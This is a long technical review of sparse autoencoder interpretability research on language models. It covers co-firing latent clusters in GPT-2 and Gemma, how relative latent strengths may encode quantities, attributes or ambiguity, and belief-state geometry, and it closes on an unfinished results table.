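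This proof assumes that the feature's values spread evenly over a whole sphere, and that the strengths are optimal for each input and can be negative. It shows which solutions score best on the objective, not which ones training reaches, and it doesn't cover autoencoders that keep a fixed number of latents active. The paper did find a related effect in those autoencoders, though. On artificial data with 16-dimensional features, halving the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that carried 90 percent of a feature from about 32 to about 647. For four-dimensional features, the number stayed near 8. Reconstruction also got worse, so the extra latents didn't indicate a better dictionary.

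The table's last column matters more for a small cluster. Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the largest total strength by 23 percent, but going from 16 to 32 lowers it by about 1.5 percent. At some point, another latent is more useful elsewhere in the dictionary, and neighbours still fire together for the values between them. An L0 penalty favours single latents more strongly because it penalises a pair twice as much as one latent, however close the two directions are.

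### Concepts that occur together

Two latents may also fire together just because the text contains both of the things they represent, as with "thunder" and "lightning". If the pairing is common enough, a wide dictionary may still include a combined latent for it, since the sparsity penalty depends on how active the latents are, regardless of why the features coincide.

Decoder directions may not distinguish related concepts from ones that merely occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of the words that appear in stretches of Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. If the compression was tight, or if training penalised large weights, words that often appeared together got related directions. This arrangement is efficient because "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas".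 The twelve months formed a circle, as they already did in the raw word counts.

The network only had to reproduce word lists, which required no knowledge of the calendar beyond these statistics. A language model does more, so its representations of the months may form a circle for other reasons too. But even when a cluster's decoder directions are similar and form a neat circle, the cluster may reflect only which words appear together in text.

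### What each cause predicts

The causes make different predictions about which latents fire together, what their relative strengths follow and what happens in a wider dictionary.

| Cause | Which latents co-fire | What their relative strengths follow | In a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse dictionary | Attributes that also fire with other partners | The strength of each attribute | Combined latents replace common pairs |
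| Hierarchy | A broad latent and several narrower ones, with gaps | Mostly which narrow latent is active | The broad latent has more gaps |
| Multi-dimensional feature | Latents for neighbouring values | A graded property that no single label names | More latents share the same span, each with a narrower range |
| Concepts that occur together | Latents for things that share a text | Nothing beyond what the two labels convey | Little changes unless the pairing is very common |

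The last cause is the easiest to test for, because a researcher can write prompts that contain one concept without the other. If the latents then fire separately and their labels still hold, there is no need to interpret them together. For a multi-dimensional feature, the most informative prompts vary the meaning in small steps. The latents' relative activation strengths should change gradually and in the right order, whereas in a hierarchy, activation should jump from one narrow latent to the next.

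Comparing dictionaries of different widths is harder than it looks in the table, because wider dictionaries often differ in L0 as well, and absorption changes with both width and L0. If two latents stop co-firing in a wider dictionary, a combined latent may have replaced them, or one may have absorbed the other's direction. Telling which happened requires looking at the decoder directions of the latents that fire instead. A single cluster can also have several causes. For example, the weekdays could occupy a true plane in the model while a hub latent marks a separate property of the token. The relative strengths of two day latents would then need a different explanation from the relative strengths of a day latent and the hub.

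## Combinations that encode a quantity or a set of attributes

In several clusters published by Clarke and colleagues, the latents seem to encode a meaning jointly. Some of these clusters encode a quantity, such as how much of a group a phrase refers to. Others combine separate attributes, such as which weekday a token names and whether a space comes before it. The evidence is better for some clusters than for others, and labelling each latent separately loses more for one kind than for the other.

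### From "some of" to "all of"

The most detailed example is cluster 4740, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It fires on the token "of" in phrases that pick out members of a group. The hub, latent 12257, seems to represent "one of" when viewed alone, but it is active on all the cluster's tokens. The spokes are latent 5004 for "one of" a known number (as in "one of five members"), latent 15441 for "some of" and latent 12649 for "all of".

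The meaning of a pair of spokes follows roughly from their two labels. The "some of" and "all of" latents fire together on "most of". The "one of n" and "all of" latents fire together on "each of" and "both of", which single out the members of a group but include every one. To compare the latents with the text, Clarke and colleagues sorted the tokens into six groups by searching the excerpt around each token for fixed phrases.

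| Group | What the excerpt contains | Spokes active with the hub |
|---|---|---|
| One of | "one of", and none of the extra words in the next row | None |
| One of n | "one of", plus a number word, an ordinal, "these", "least", "any" or "each" | 5004 |
| Each of | "each of", "both of", "either of", "neither of" or "every one of" | 5004 and 12649 |
| Some of | "some of" | 15441 |
| Most of | "many of", "most of", "almost all of" or "nearly all of" | 15441 and 12649 |
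| All of | "all of", without "almost" or "nearly" | 12649 |

The active latents matched these groups well. The least clear boundary was between "one of" and "one of n", and the team suspects some excerpts were in the wrong group because the total was only implied or came much earlier in the text.

The text patterns are crude, though. They match anywhere in the excerpt, so a sentence with "one of" in one place and an unrelated "first" in another counts as "one of n". They also put "neither of" in the same category as "both of", although the two have opposite meanings. An average over the whole category can't show whether the same two spokes fire on both phrases. If they do, the combination probably encodes a small, known group and not the quantity "all".

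Both spokes are on for "many of" and for "almost all of", so only their strengths can distinguish these phrases. On "many of", the "some of" latent is the stronger one. On "almost all of", the "all of" latent is. Clarke and colleagues describe a continuous shift from one to the other as the quantity grows, and this is their main evidence that relative strength carries meaning. (The patterns they list put both phrases in the "most of" group, so the finer comparison needs a further split that the post doesn't list.)

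Part of this shift could come from the wording rather than the quantity, because "almost all of" contains "all of", and a latent that only detects those words would fire strongly on it. Comparing "many of" with "most of" would be fairer, because neither contains "some" or "all". Phrases such as "a third of", "half of" and "90 percent of" would be better still, because one could plot the ratio of the two strengths against an actual proportion. With only two phrases, the predicted order would come up half the time by chance.

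It would also help to see strengths for individual tokens. The published evidence for a gradual shift consists of averages for each group of phrases, and an average can change smoothly even if the strengths on individual tokens don't. For example, if the "all of" latent were always either fully on or off, but on for a larger share of the "almost all of" tokens than of the "many of" tokens, its average would still rise.

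A similar cluster also appears at layer 18. Another dictionary for layer 12, with the same width but an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, has a similar cluster of five latents that separates the categories much more sharply. The language model's activations are the same in both cases, so the amount of blending must depend partly on the dictionary. A hub and two spokes make up about 4 percent of the active latents on an average token when L0 is 80, and about 14 percent when it is 22. Training a sparser dictionary therefore more strongly favors using a single latent for "most of", or leaving the finer differences in the reconstruction error.

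The hub is active whenever a spoke is. Each spoke could absorb the hub's direction and still reproduce the original vectors, but only if the hub and that spoke always fired in the same proportion. Since the hub remains a separate latent, either its strength varies in a way that the spokes don't capture, or training did not find the sparser solution.

### A weekday and a missing space

The weekday cluster at layer 0 of GPT-2 Small encodes both which weekday a token names and whether the token begins with a space. GPT-2 has separate tokens for " Monday" and "Monday". Each of the seven spokes fires on one weekday, with or without the space. The hub, latent 8838, fires with the spoke only when the space is missing, at roughly the same strength.

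A researcher labelling latents one by one would probably call the hub a duplicate of the real "Tuesday" latent, 14244, because the two promote very similar words and have very similar strongest examples. Clarke and colleagues conclude that some latents are best understood as part of a cluster.

This is a good argument for looking at the cluster, but it doesn't show that the hub lacks a meaning of its own. "Weekday without a leading space" labels a single latent and fits the tokens in the plot. The mistake comes from relying on the strongest examples, which are Tuesdays. Sampling the hub's weaker activations too could have revealed the other six days without clustering.

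The strengths are harder to explain with separate labels. The Monday latent fires at about half its usual strength when the hub is active, but it would be as strong on "Monday" as on " Monday" if the dictionary only added "no space" to "Monday". It is weaker possibly because the hub's direction already includes some of what all weekdays have in common, leaving less for the spoke to add. The spokes are also weaker on abbreviations, such as " Fri" compared with " Friday". A weak Friday latent can mean either a missing space or a shortened word, and the hub's activity helps distinguish the two.

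The months have a similar cluster in the same layer, but a different hub, latent 10676, marks the missing space. The dictionary reuses one missing-space latent across the words in a family but has a separate one for each family. This uses fewer latents than having one for every combination, though the parts are less general than Olah's colours and shapes. A fully compositional code would use one latent for the missing space and combine it with any word.

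Other hubs at layer 0 seem to separate "-ise" from "-ize" spellings, "-ist" from "-ism" endings, and words like "German" from their plurals. Gemma has similar clusters. In one, latent 14044 appears to distinguish past from present, while latents 1072 and 16063 distinguish "begin" from "start". Together, these three latents cover the four words "begin", "began", "start" and "started". Another cluster separates "high" and "low" from their comparative and superlative forms.

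Most of these attributes concern the form of a word, and at layer 0 of GPT-2 the residual stream contains little beyond the token's own embedding. The dictionary may therefore be compressing a short list of fixed vectors. One could test without a dictionary whether the language model also represents a leading space as a separate attribute. The test is to subtract the vector for " Monday" from the vector for "Monday" and do the same for the other six days. If the seven differences are nearly identical, the model has a reusable direction for the missing space, at least for weekdays.

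### Position in a web address

A cluster at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small fires on the strings of random characters that follow the slash in social media links, such as "e2zNEIdX" in a Twitter address. Its five latents are active mainly on tokens of one or two characters. When Clarke and colleagues plotted only the single-character tokens, the points were ordered by their distance from the start of the string. Four of the latents are most active over different sections of the string, and the fifth, latent 19054, fires mostly on lower-case letters.

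The published plots cover positions 0 to 10, which makes eleven values for four latents. If each latent is on over one unbroken stretch of the string, knowing which latents are on would not be enough to distinguish all eleven. Four stretches have eight ends, two of which mark where the cluster's activity begins and stops. The other six divide the string between those two points into at most seven parts. If the cluster does identify all eleven positions, some of the information must be in how strongly the latents fire.

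It is still unknown whether the cluster's activation strengths are enough to identify a single token's position. The plots show only average strengths at each position, and the strengths at two positions with different averages may still overlap too much to tell the positions apart on a single token. Clarke and colleagues propose training one classifier to predict position from the cluster's strengths and another to predict it from the model's full activations. Comparing the two would show how much of the model's information about position the cluster captures. A third classifier, given only which latents are on, would also be useful, because the difference in accuracy between it and the classifier given strengths would measure what the strengths contribute.

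Even a precise result wouldn't show that the language model represents position as a combination of parts. The team points out that a wider dictionary might have one latent for each position, which would make the combination unnecessary. Also, if each latent responds to a stretch of neighbouring positions, the cluster is more like a series of overlapping ranges than a set of attributes.

### Number words and ordinals

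Number words seem well suited to a combination of latents because they have a natural order and a limited range. Cluster 1370, at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, covers "two" to "ten" but not "one" or digits such as "2". The strengths of its latents 8129 and 6449 change with the size of the number. Clarke and colleagues describe this as encoding a quantity by strength, without composition. They found no cluster at that layer that separates these words more cleanly.

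If one latent's strength is enough to put the numbers in order, a ratio doesn't need to be interpreted. Two latents that both follow the same quantity may even be largely redundant. The order could also reflect how often the words occurred in training rather than their size, since smaller number words are generally more common in English. The team adjusted one chart for the smaller number of examples with high numbers, which makes the averages easier to compare but doesn't separate size from frequency. Adding "hundred", which is large but common, would help separate the two.

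In cluster 511, at layer 21 of Gemma, the lower ordinal words each have a fairly specific latent. From about "fifth" onwards, the words mostly activate latent 901, and the plot no longer separates them clearly. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the strength of latent 901, possibly relative to latent 523, encodes which of these higher ordinals is present. A weaker interpretation is that latent 901 responds to higher ordinals in general. The poor separation in the plot favours this interpretation, and latents outside the cluster may distinguish the individual words.

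This cluster also contains three latents whose strongest examples are all "first". On prompts that contained each ordinal equally often, only latent 7341 clearly preferred "first", while the other two fired about equally on all the ordinals. As with the weekday hub, the strongest examples were misleading, and the custom prompts corrected this by showing how each latent responds to the less common words. The same method would also work on a single latent.

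### Composition and overlapping detectors

Clarke and colleagues apply the term "composition" to the quantity phrases, the weekdays and the web addresses, but these clusters combine latents in different ways. In true composition, each latent keeps its own meaning in every combination. For example, the token "Monday" names a Monday and has no space, so the labels of its two latents are both correct.

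The "all of" latent fires on "most of", even though the two phrases differ in meaning. Its label describes one end of a scale, and its activity tapers off towards the other end. The "some of" latent does the reverse, so the two overlap in the middle. Labelling them separately is misleading there, because a phrase in the middle of the scale means something that neither label describes.

If latents are compositional, a researcher can mostly label them one at a time and combine the labels. The cluster helps to find the right labels, as it did for the weekday hub, but is less necessary once they are known. Overlapping detectors are less compositional in the usual sense, but a researcher has more need to read them together.

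The two arrangements should produce different patterns of strength. Attributes should vary freely, so a plot of one latent's strength against the other's should include tokens with either attribute alone, with both, and with neither. With overlapping detectors, one latent should weaken as the other strengthens. As a phrase moves along the scale, their strengths might go from (6, 0) through (4, 2) and (2, 4) to (0, 6), so one strength largely predicts the other. The shift from "some of" to "all of" looks like this second pattern. Differences in overall strength would scatter the points, so the comparison should use both the ratio of the two strengths and their total.

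New combinations provide another test. Latent 5004 seems to respond to both a single member and a known total. If it represents the known total, it should fire with the "some of" latent on "some of the five members". If it fires only on "one of five members" and similar phrases, it detects a particular kind of phrase. For the weekdays, one could measure how the missing space changes the activation strengths for six of the days and use this to predict the strengths for the seventh. The prediction should hold if the latents compose, but could fail if the cluster memorised its examples.

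Changing one latent's strength inside the language model would show whether the model, and not just the dictionary, uses the parts separately. If it does, raising the "no space" hub on " Monday" should change what the model predicts about spacing without making it predict a different day.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

Bolik and colleagues measured how many latents their 200 nouns lost when adjectives came before them. They put each phrase in the sentence "This is a …" and calculated what share of the plain noun's latents had switched off:

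R = (latents active on the plain noun but not on the noun with adjectives) / (latents active on the plain noun)

R was typically between 20 and 60 percent, whereas it would be close to zero if adjectives only added meaning. In most of the models, from GPT-2 Small to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, R with a single adjective levelled off at around 50 percent in the deeper layers, so a noun with 80 active latents would lose about 40 of them. Going from one adjective to five raised R by roughly 20 percentage points.

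The test doesn't separate the noun's meaning from its grammatical position, though. An added adjective separates the noun from "a", so a latent that detects a noun directly after an article should switch off. This may help to explain why the first adjective usually had the largest effect, since the noun already followed an adjective when later ones were added. Bolik and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the model treats a described noun as a different kind of phrase from a bare one.

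The test treats latents as either on or off, so a latent that falls from just above its threshold to just below it counts as lost, while one that falls from 10 to 2 counts as unchanged. In the weekday cluster, a spoke that drops to half its strength would not change this measure if it stays above the threshold.

To see whether the lost latents were close to firing or strongly negative, the team examined the encoder's output before the cut-off that sets weak responses to zero. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, up to about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers. At the layer where they were lost, about 80 percent of these were near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. Most had therefore faded rather than being actively opposed by the rest of the activation. In Mistral 7B, however, almost all such latents were negative. "Near zero" also covers everything up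 to the firing threshold, including latents that only just missed it.

Neither feature absorption nor interference seems to account for all of the loss. The dictionaries for Gemma 3 use a training method that reduces feature absorption, yet they lost latents at rates similar to those of other dictionaries. This comparison is loose, since the other dictionaries were for different models and some kept a fixed number of latents active. Interference can occur because decoder directions aren't perpendicular, so adding some of them can push other latents below their thresholds. Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation vector and counted how many latents switched off. In Gemma's early and middle layers, the losses were sometimes as large as those from real adjectives. But the losses from random combinations didn't rise with depth as those from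 adjectives did.

The experiment doesn't show whether small clusters are more stable than their members. When an adjective switches off one latent, a neighbouring latent in the same cluster may take over its contribution. One could test this by decoding each cluster's strengths on the plain noun and on the described noun, and comparing the resulting vectors. If the vectors stay similar while the active latents change, the cluster's span is a more stable description of the noun than the individual latents are. Grouping the latents doesn't fix the instability if the vectors change too.

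### Swapping countries and relations

Deng, Hu and colleagues tested composition by changing latents inside Gemma 2 2B and observing its answers. The 2025 version of their paper, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered facts about countries. The 2026 version, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, added translation and verb forms, such as the past tense.

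Their groups differ from the clusters discussed so far. The researchers took the five strongest latents on each token of a prompt, at every layer. They linked latents in adjacent layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and they removed latents that fire on more than 1 percent of general text. The remaining latents formed connected groups, called components, which can run through many layers. The researchers then selected components for ten countries and for three relations: capital, currency and language.

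When the researchers switched off the China component on a question about China's capital, the model still favoured a capital, but not China's. The probability of "Beijing" had been 97 percent, and afterwards "Madrid" came first with 39 percent. In further tests, the researchers also amplified a component for another country or relation. Replacing China with Nigeria on a question about language led to the answer "English". Changing both the country and the relation made the model answer a question about China's currency with Nigeria's capital.

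They compared the components with a simpler method that changes only the single most influential latent for each country or relation.

| Change to a question about a country | Whole component | Single latent |
|---|---|---|
| Different country | 96% | 83% |
| Different relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both at once | 90% | 75% |

The components worked better in every case, which Deng and colleagues take as evidence that groups of latents represent concepts together. But a component can include latents from many layers, while the single latent belongs to one. The China component spans nearly all layers, and many of its members may be the same feature found by successive dictionaries, so its advantage could come from changing the model in more places. A fairer comparison would allow one latent per layer or restrict the component to a single layer.

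Combining two changes also seems to work for single latents. If changing the country and changing the relation succeeded independently, both would succeed in about 89 percent of cases with components and 69 percent with single latents. The actual rates were 90 and 75 percent. The country and the relation therefore behave much like separate parts, with or without grouping the latents. Components gave similar rates on the larger Gemma 2 9B, including 92 percent for both changes at once.

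Results on the other tasks were weaker. For translation, changing the word worked in 75 percent of cases and changing the language in 98 percent, but changing both worked in only 64 percent. For verbs, the rates were 48, 23 and 19 percent. Changing the relation never produced a correct synonym, antonym or past tense. The researchers chose and combined components by hand, using different rules for different tasks, so the best rates may partly reflect that selection.

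Removing a component usually left unrelated abilities intact. With country components switched off, the model still answered every question about other countries and relations correctly, and its translation accuracy fell only to 93 percent. Removing verb components reduced accuracy to between 63 and 73 percent on all three tasks. This is further evidence that countries and relations are fairly separate and that the verb components are not.

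The country components mostly begin in the first layer, while the relation components are concentrated in the later ones. So the model may combine a country with a relation through computation across layers, without representing the pair as a blend at any point. The experiment also amplified every latent in a component by the same proportion of its maximum strength, so it didn't test whether their relative strengths matter. A direct test on the "of" cluster would lower the "some of" latent and raise the "all of" latent in small steps on the same prompt. If the model uses their ratio, its predictions about how many members of the group are left over should change gradually.

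## Blends on tokens with more than one reading

Some of the clusters that Clarke and colleagues found fire on tokens with several possible uses, such as the word "how". Each use has its own latent or latents, and several fire together when the use is unclear. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the latents' relative strengths may show how much weight the language model gives to each interpretation. If so, they could help check whether a model represents both meanings of an ambiguous instruction. But latents could fire together on such tokens for other reasons.

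### The uses of "how"

Cluster 787 consists of five latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and fires mostly on "how". The plot of its tokens separates three uses of the word: degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("guidelines on how doctors can ethically use") and direct questions ("How did you guys meet?"). Latent 817 marks questions and another latent marks degree, but tokens at the manner end activate two latents, 11726 and 23664. The team found no region for exclamations such as "How very interesting!".

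Clarke and colleagues picked tokens along the path from one end of the plot to another. From the question end to the degree end, latent 817 weakens as the degree latent strengthens, and the cluster's other latents fire weakly. The tokens in the middle were also harder to classify, such as one in "how I train you", a phrase that could belong to a question or a statement.

The gradual change in strengths is weaker evidence than it looks, because a token's position on the plot is calculated from its strengths. If we pick tokens at even steps from a point where only latent 817 is active to a point where only the degree latent is, latent 817's strength has to fall and the degree latent's has to rise, unless other latents account for the movement. The plot does show that tokens with intermediate strengths exist, but not that they are more ambiguous, which the team judged from a few examples. A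 better test would have readers rate the ambiguity of a random sample of tokens without seeing the strengths.

The readers should also see only the text up to and including "how", because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and its vector for a token can't depend on later words. At "how" in "how I train you", the model has not yet received "I train you" or a question mark. It also hasn't received "difficult" when the degree latent fires in "how difficult this issue is". The latents must be responding to the earlier words or to the form of "how" itself.

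The published examples contain strong cues of this kind. All ten examples for the question latent use the capitalized "How", which is a different token from "how". In all ten examples for manner, a preposition such as "on" or "about" comes just before "how", and in six of the ten for degree, the preceding word is "just". The labels fit the examples less well than these cues do. "How bad is his rampage" appears among the questions although it also concerns a degree, and "about how much wetland methane" appears under manner although it concerns an amount. The latents may therefore detect typical lead-ins, which usually introduce the use in the label.

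### Possessors and apostrophes

Cluster 4334, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on possessive endings. The active token is either the "s" after an apostrophe or the apostrophe itself, as in "sellers'". The plot has three corners, and a different latent dominates at each.

| Corner | Latent | Some published examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 5799 | "lattice's", "fields'", "result's" |
| Named people or groups | 9754 | "Fisher's", "Lester's", "Buyer's" |
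| Generic people | 4572 | "sellers'", "plaintiffs'", "Jones'" |

Between two corners, one latent's strength falls roughly linearly as the other's rises. Clarke and colleagues again suggest that the blends reflect ambiguity, and they again picked the tokens from the plot.

Ambiguity is a less natural explanation here, because the model has already processed the possessor when it reaches the apostrophe. A possessor can be hard to classify without being ambiguous. "Fisher's exact test" contains a person's name, but the whole phrase names a procedure. The team also lists collective possessors, as in "the company's profits", which have no corner of their own. These may well fall between people and objects, even though the meaning of "company" is clear.

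Spelling seems to matter too. The firing token is the letter "s" in all eight examples for the named corner and the apostrophe in all eight for the generic corner. The generic examples include the names "Jones'" and "Majors'", while the named ones include "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals". Perhaps latent 4572 mostly responds to a bare apostrophe after a person, and latent 9754 to an "s". The object latent isn't tied to either form, since its examples are evenly split. Comparing "Jones's" with "Jones'" would help test whether spelling matters to the other two, because the spelling changes while the person stays the same.

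### Three explanations for a blend

A blend on one of these tokens could reflect the model's uncertainty, with each latent firing more strongly the more likely its reading is given the earlier text. Alternatively, both meanings could be present, as in a pun or in "How bad is his rampage", which is both a question and about degree. The latents could also be detectors with overlapping ranges, each responding to cues such as a capital letter or a preposition, so that a token with cues for both would activate both.

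| Explanation | What should change the blend | What should leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The model is undecided | Earlier text that makes one reading less likely | Cues that don't affect how likely each reading is |
| Both meanings are present | Rewording that removes one meaning | More context that confirms both |
| Two detectors overlap | The usual cues, even when the meaning is already clear | Evidence for a reading without its usual cues |

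In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a blend reflects uncertainty between readings or overlapping detectors, because a cue for a reading usually also makes that reading more likely. For example, "just" before "how" usually does introduce a degree. Testing this requires sentences in which the cue and the rest of the context point to different readings, such as "I asked for step-by-step instructions, and she showed me just how". Here the manner latents should be strong if the blend follows likelihood, and the degree latent should be strong if it follows cues.

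The explanations also have different implications for wider dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues think clusters caused by ambiguity may grow as more meanings get their own latents, because wordplay would still require several to fire together. They also consider the opposite outcome, in which each common ambiguity gets its own latent. Such a latent couldn't express the relative weights of the meanings.

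### Word vectors as sums of senses

Meanings can be combined in a weighted sum without any uncertainty. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, learned from the words that surround it in a large body of text. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that if a word has several senses, its vector is approximately a sum of vectors for those senses:

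v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie as clothing) + α₂v(tie as a drawn match) + …

Each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that sense, so none is negative. These weights follow from their model of text, in which a slowly changing topic determines which words are likely. In this model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its surroundings. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" concern clothing, so do three quarters of the surroundings in that average, and the clothing sense gets a weight of 0.75.

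To test this, the researchers merged random pairs of words into artificial words with two known senses. With ten merged pairs, the trained vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was at least 0.75. For real words, they built the sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The average cosine between a word's vector and the span of its senses was 0.72 to 0.76. A random vector in 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others. Comparing each word's vector with the senses of a different word would have been a stricter baseline, since vectors made from ordinary text are probably somewhat similar to each other.

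Arora and colleagues then recovered word senses with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, using at most five for each word. This method is similar to a sparse autoencoder. The directions for "tie" included ones for clothing, match results and cables. The last one or two directions for a word were often mistakes.

The weights in these sums are the same wherever a word appears. They measure how common each sense is in general, not how the word is used in a particular sentence. A language model's embedding of a token is also the same in every context, so a dictionary for an early layer could contain similar blends with fixed weights.

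The researchers also calculated weights for a particular context. For sense a of word w in context c, the weight is

p(a | c, w) ∝ p(a | w) × p(a | c) / p(a)

The probability of each sense of a word depends on how often the word has that sense and how strongly the context favours it. Suppose 80 percent of the uses of "tie" concern clothing and 20 percent concern matches, and a sports report favours the match sense by a factor of twelve. Multiplying gives 0.8 for clothing and 2.4 for matches, which become 25 and 75 percent when scaled to sum to one. Adding the two sense vectors in these proportions gives a blend that encodes the probabilities. The researchers constructed this blend themselves, so it illustrates how a model could encode uncertainty but isn't evidence that any language model does.

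### Word senses in sparse autoencoders

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries for GPT-2 Small separate the senses of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both sentences. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent fires most strongly on the word in both sentences.

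When the meanings differed, the strongest latents differed more often at about layer 6 and later. This fits the idea that the model resolves a word's sense gradually. However, a dictionary whose latents fire at random gets the best possible score on this measure, so part of the improvement could come from latents firing less consistently.

This test can't detect blends, because it uses only the strongest latent. If the latents for two senses have strengths of 6 and 5 in one sentence and 5 and 6 in another, the test counts these nearly identical blends as different. It also counts strengths of 6 and 0 as the same as 6 and 5, although only the second pair is a blend. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing the whole distribution of activations.

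Some co-firing on words with several senses seems to come from the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 words from a corpus annotated with word senses and looked for latents that fire about equally on two unrelated senses of a word. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the layer of the "how" cluster, these made up about 18 percent of the latents active on a word in a dictionary of 32,000 latents and about 22 percent in one of 128,000, so a wider dictionary did not remove them. Across all the layers and models tested, the figure ranged from 18 to 36 percent.

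A latent for the word "bank" would fire alongside a latent for either of its senses, even when the meaning was clear. These latents would form a hub-and-spoke graph, with the word latent linked to each sense latent. But the clusters Clarke examined on ambiguous words were almost fully connected, so latents for word forms probably don't explain them on their own.

The annotators read whole sentences, but GPT-2 had only the words up to the target. Some of these latents may fire on both senses because the words that settle the sense come later. The missing context can't explain the whole effect of word form, because BERT, which processes the entire sentence at once, has a similar pattern. Ait Hou and Hwa found more overlap in BERT's neurons between two senses of one word than between two words with the same meaning.

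### Belief states

If a blend does reflect a model's uncertainty between readings, its proportions might be probabilities. The best evidence that transformers can represent probabilities this way comes from artificial sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated sequences with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can't always tell which state the model is in, but can assign a probability to each state. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state.

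One of their machines repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. It is in state A before the fixed 0, B before the fixed 1 and C before the random token. The observer starts by assigning the three states equal probabilities and revises them after every token.

| Tokens seen so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
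| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After a single 1, the machine has emitted either the fixed 1 or a random token that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely an explanation, so state C gets twice the probability of state A. A second 1 removes all doubt, because two in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by the random token. In general, if η is the current belief and T(x) is the table of probabilities for emitting x while moving from one state to another, the new belief is

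η′ = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x)

The observer gives the next token an equal chance of being 0 or 1 both before seeing any tokens and after seeing "1, 0". But its belief states differ in the two cases, and so do its predictions for the tokens after that.

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle with a corner for each state. The three probabilities are the point's barycentric coordinates, which means that the point is the average of the corners weighted by those probabilities. A belief of (1/2, 1/2, 0) is halfway along the edge between the first two corners, and a belief that is certain of one state is at that state's corner. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called a simplex.

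Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on another three-state machine, whose belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. They fitted a linear map from the residual stream, which has 64 numbers per token in this model, to the correct beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs between inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the result isn't just due to the residual stream having many dimensions.

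The transformer represented different beliefs differently even for a machine whose belief states often share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variance in distances between the model's representations, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-token predictions. To recover the beliefs for this machine, the researchers had to combine the activations from all the layers.

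A transformer can therefore store probabilities as proportions of a few directions. If a dictionary had one latent for each corner, dividing each latent's strength by the total would give approximate probabilities, so strengths of 3 and 1 would mean 75 and 25 percent. But these transformers only had to learn one small machine, and English has no known list of hidden states to compare a model's activations with.

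*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language by adding a hidden variable to text written by Gemma 2 2B. As the model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated decoder directions. At each token, the direction stayed the same with 95 percent probability and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text.

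Because Jerpelea controlled the process, he or she could calculate the ideal belief about the current direction at every token. A linear map from the small model's activations accounted for 49 percent of the variance in these beliefs. It also identified the current direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer. However, a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven with equal probability scored 41 and 52 percent. Most of the match therefore seems to require only that a model recognise how each direction affects the text. The first model's additional 8 points of variance are better evidence that it combined this recognition with knowledge of which changes were likely.

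Jerpelea distinguishes a belief about eight states from the arrangement of those states. In the model trained on the ring, the average activations for the eight states contained a circle, and the right order of states fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 orders. The control model had no such circle, but the beliefs could still be estimated fairly well from its activations. We therefore can't infer one from the other, which matters for any claim that blends of weekday latents express uncertainty between weekdays.

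### A search for belief states in Gemma

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similar triangles in Gemma 2 9B, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents at layer 20. The method first groups latents whose decoder directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace, whether or not the latents fire together. For each group, it computes the group's contribution r on every token where at least one of its latents is active. A small neural network then fits a few corners so that each r is approximately a weighted average of them. The weights are the token's barycentric coordinates.

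In a trial on a small transformer whose training data combined five hidden machines, this method recovered all five, with an average R² (the share of variance that a prediction accounts for) of 0.61. In Gemma, it produced 13 promising clusters of 4 to 26 latents each. Eleven had three corners and two had four. Three of the random groups of latents that Levinson assembled as controls passed the same geometric screening.

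A triangle could also appear because latents divide a subject between them, which Levinson calls tiling. In that case, the best single latent should predict the model's output as well as the coordinates do. To test this, Levinson took the 50 tokens whose next-token log-probabilities varied most. For each token, Levinson fit one linear model to predict the log-probability from the coordinates and others to predict it from one latent at a time. A cluster passes if the coordinates usually predict better than the best single latent. Levinson ran the test separately on text positions near the corners and on positions in the interior, where a true blend should matter most.

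Three of the 13 clusters passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed in both regions, so five passed in at least one. According to the results table and the text, none of the random clusters passed, but the table's caption mentions one that did.

| Cluster | Latents | Near the corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
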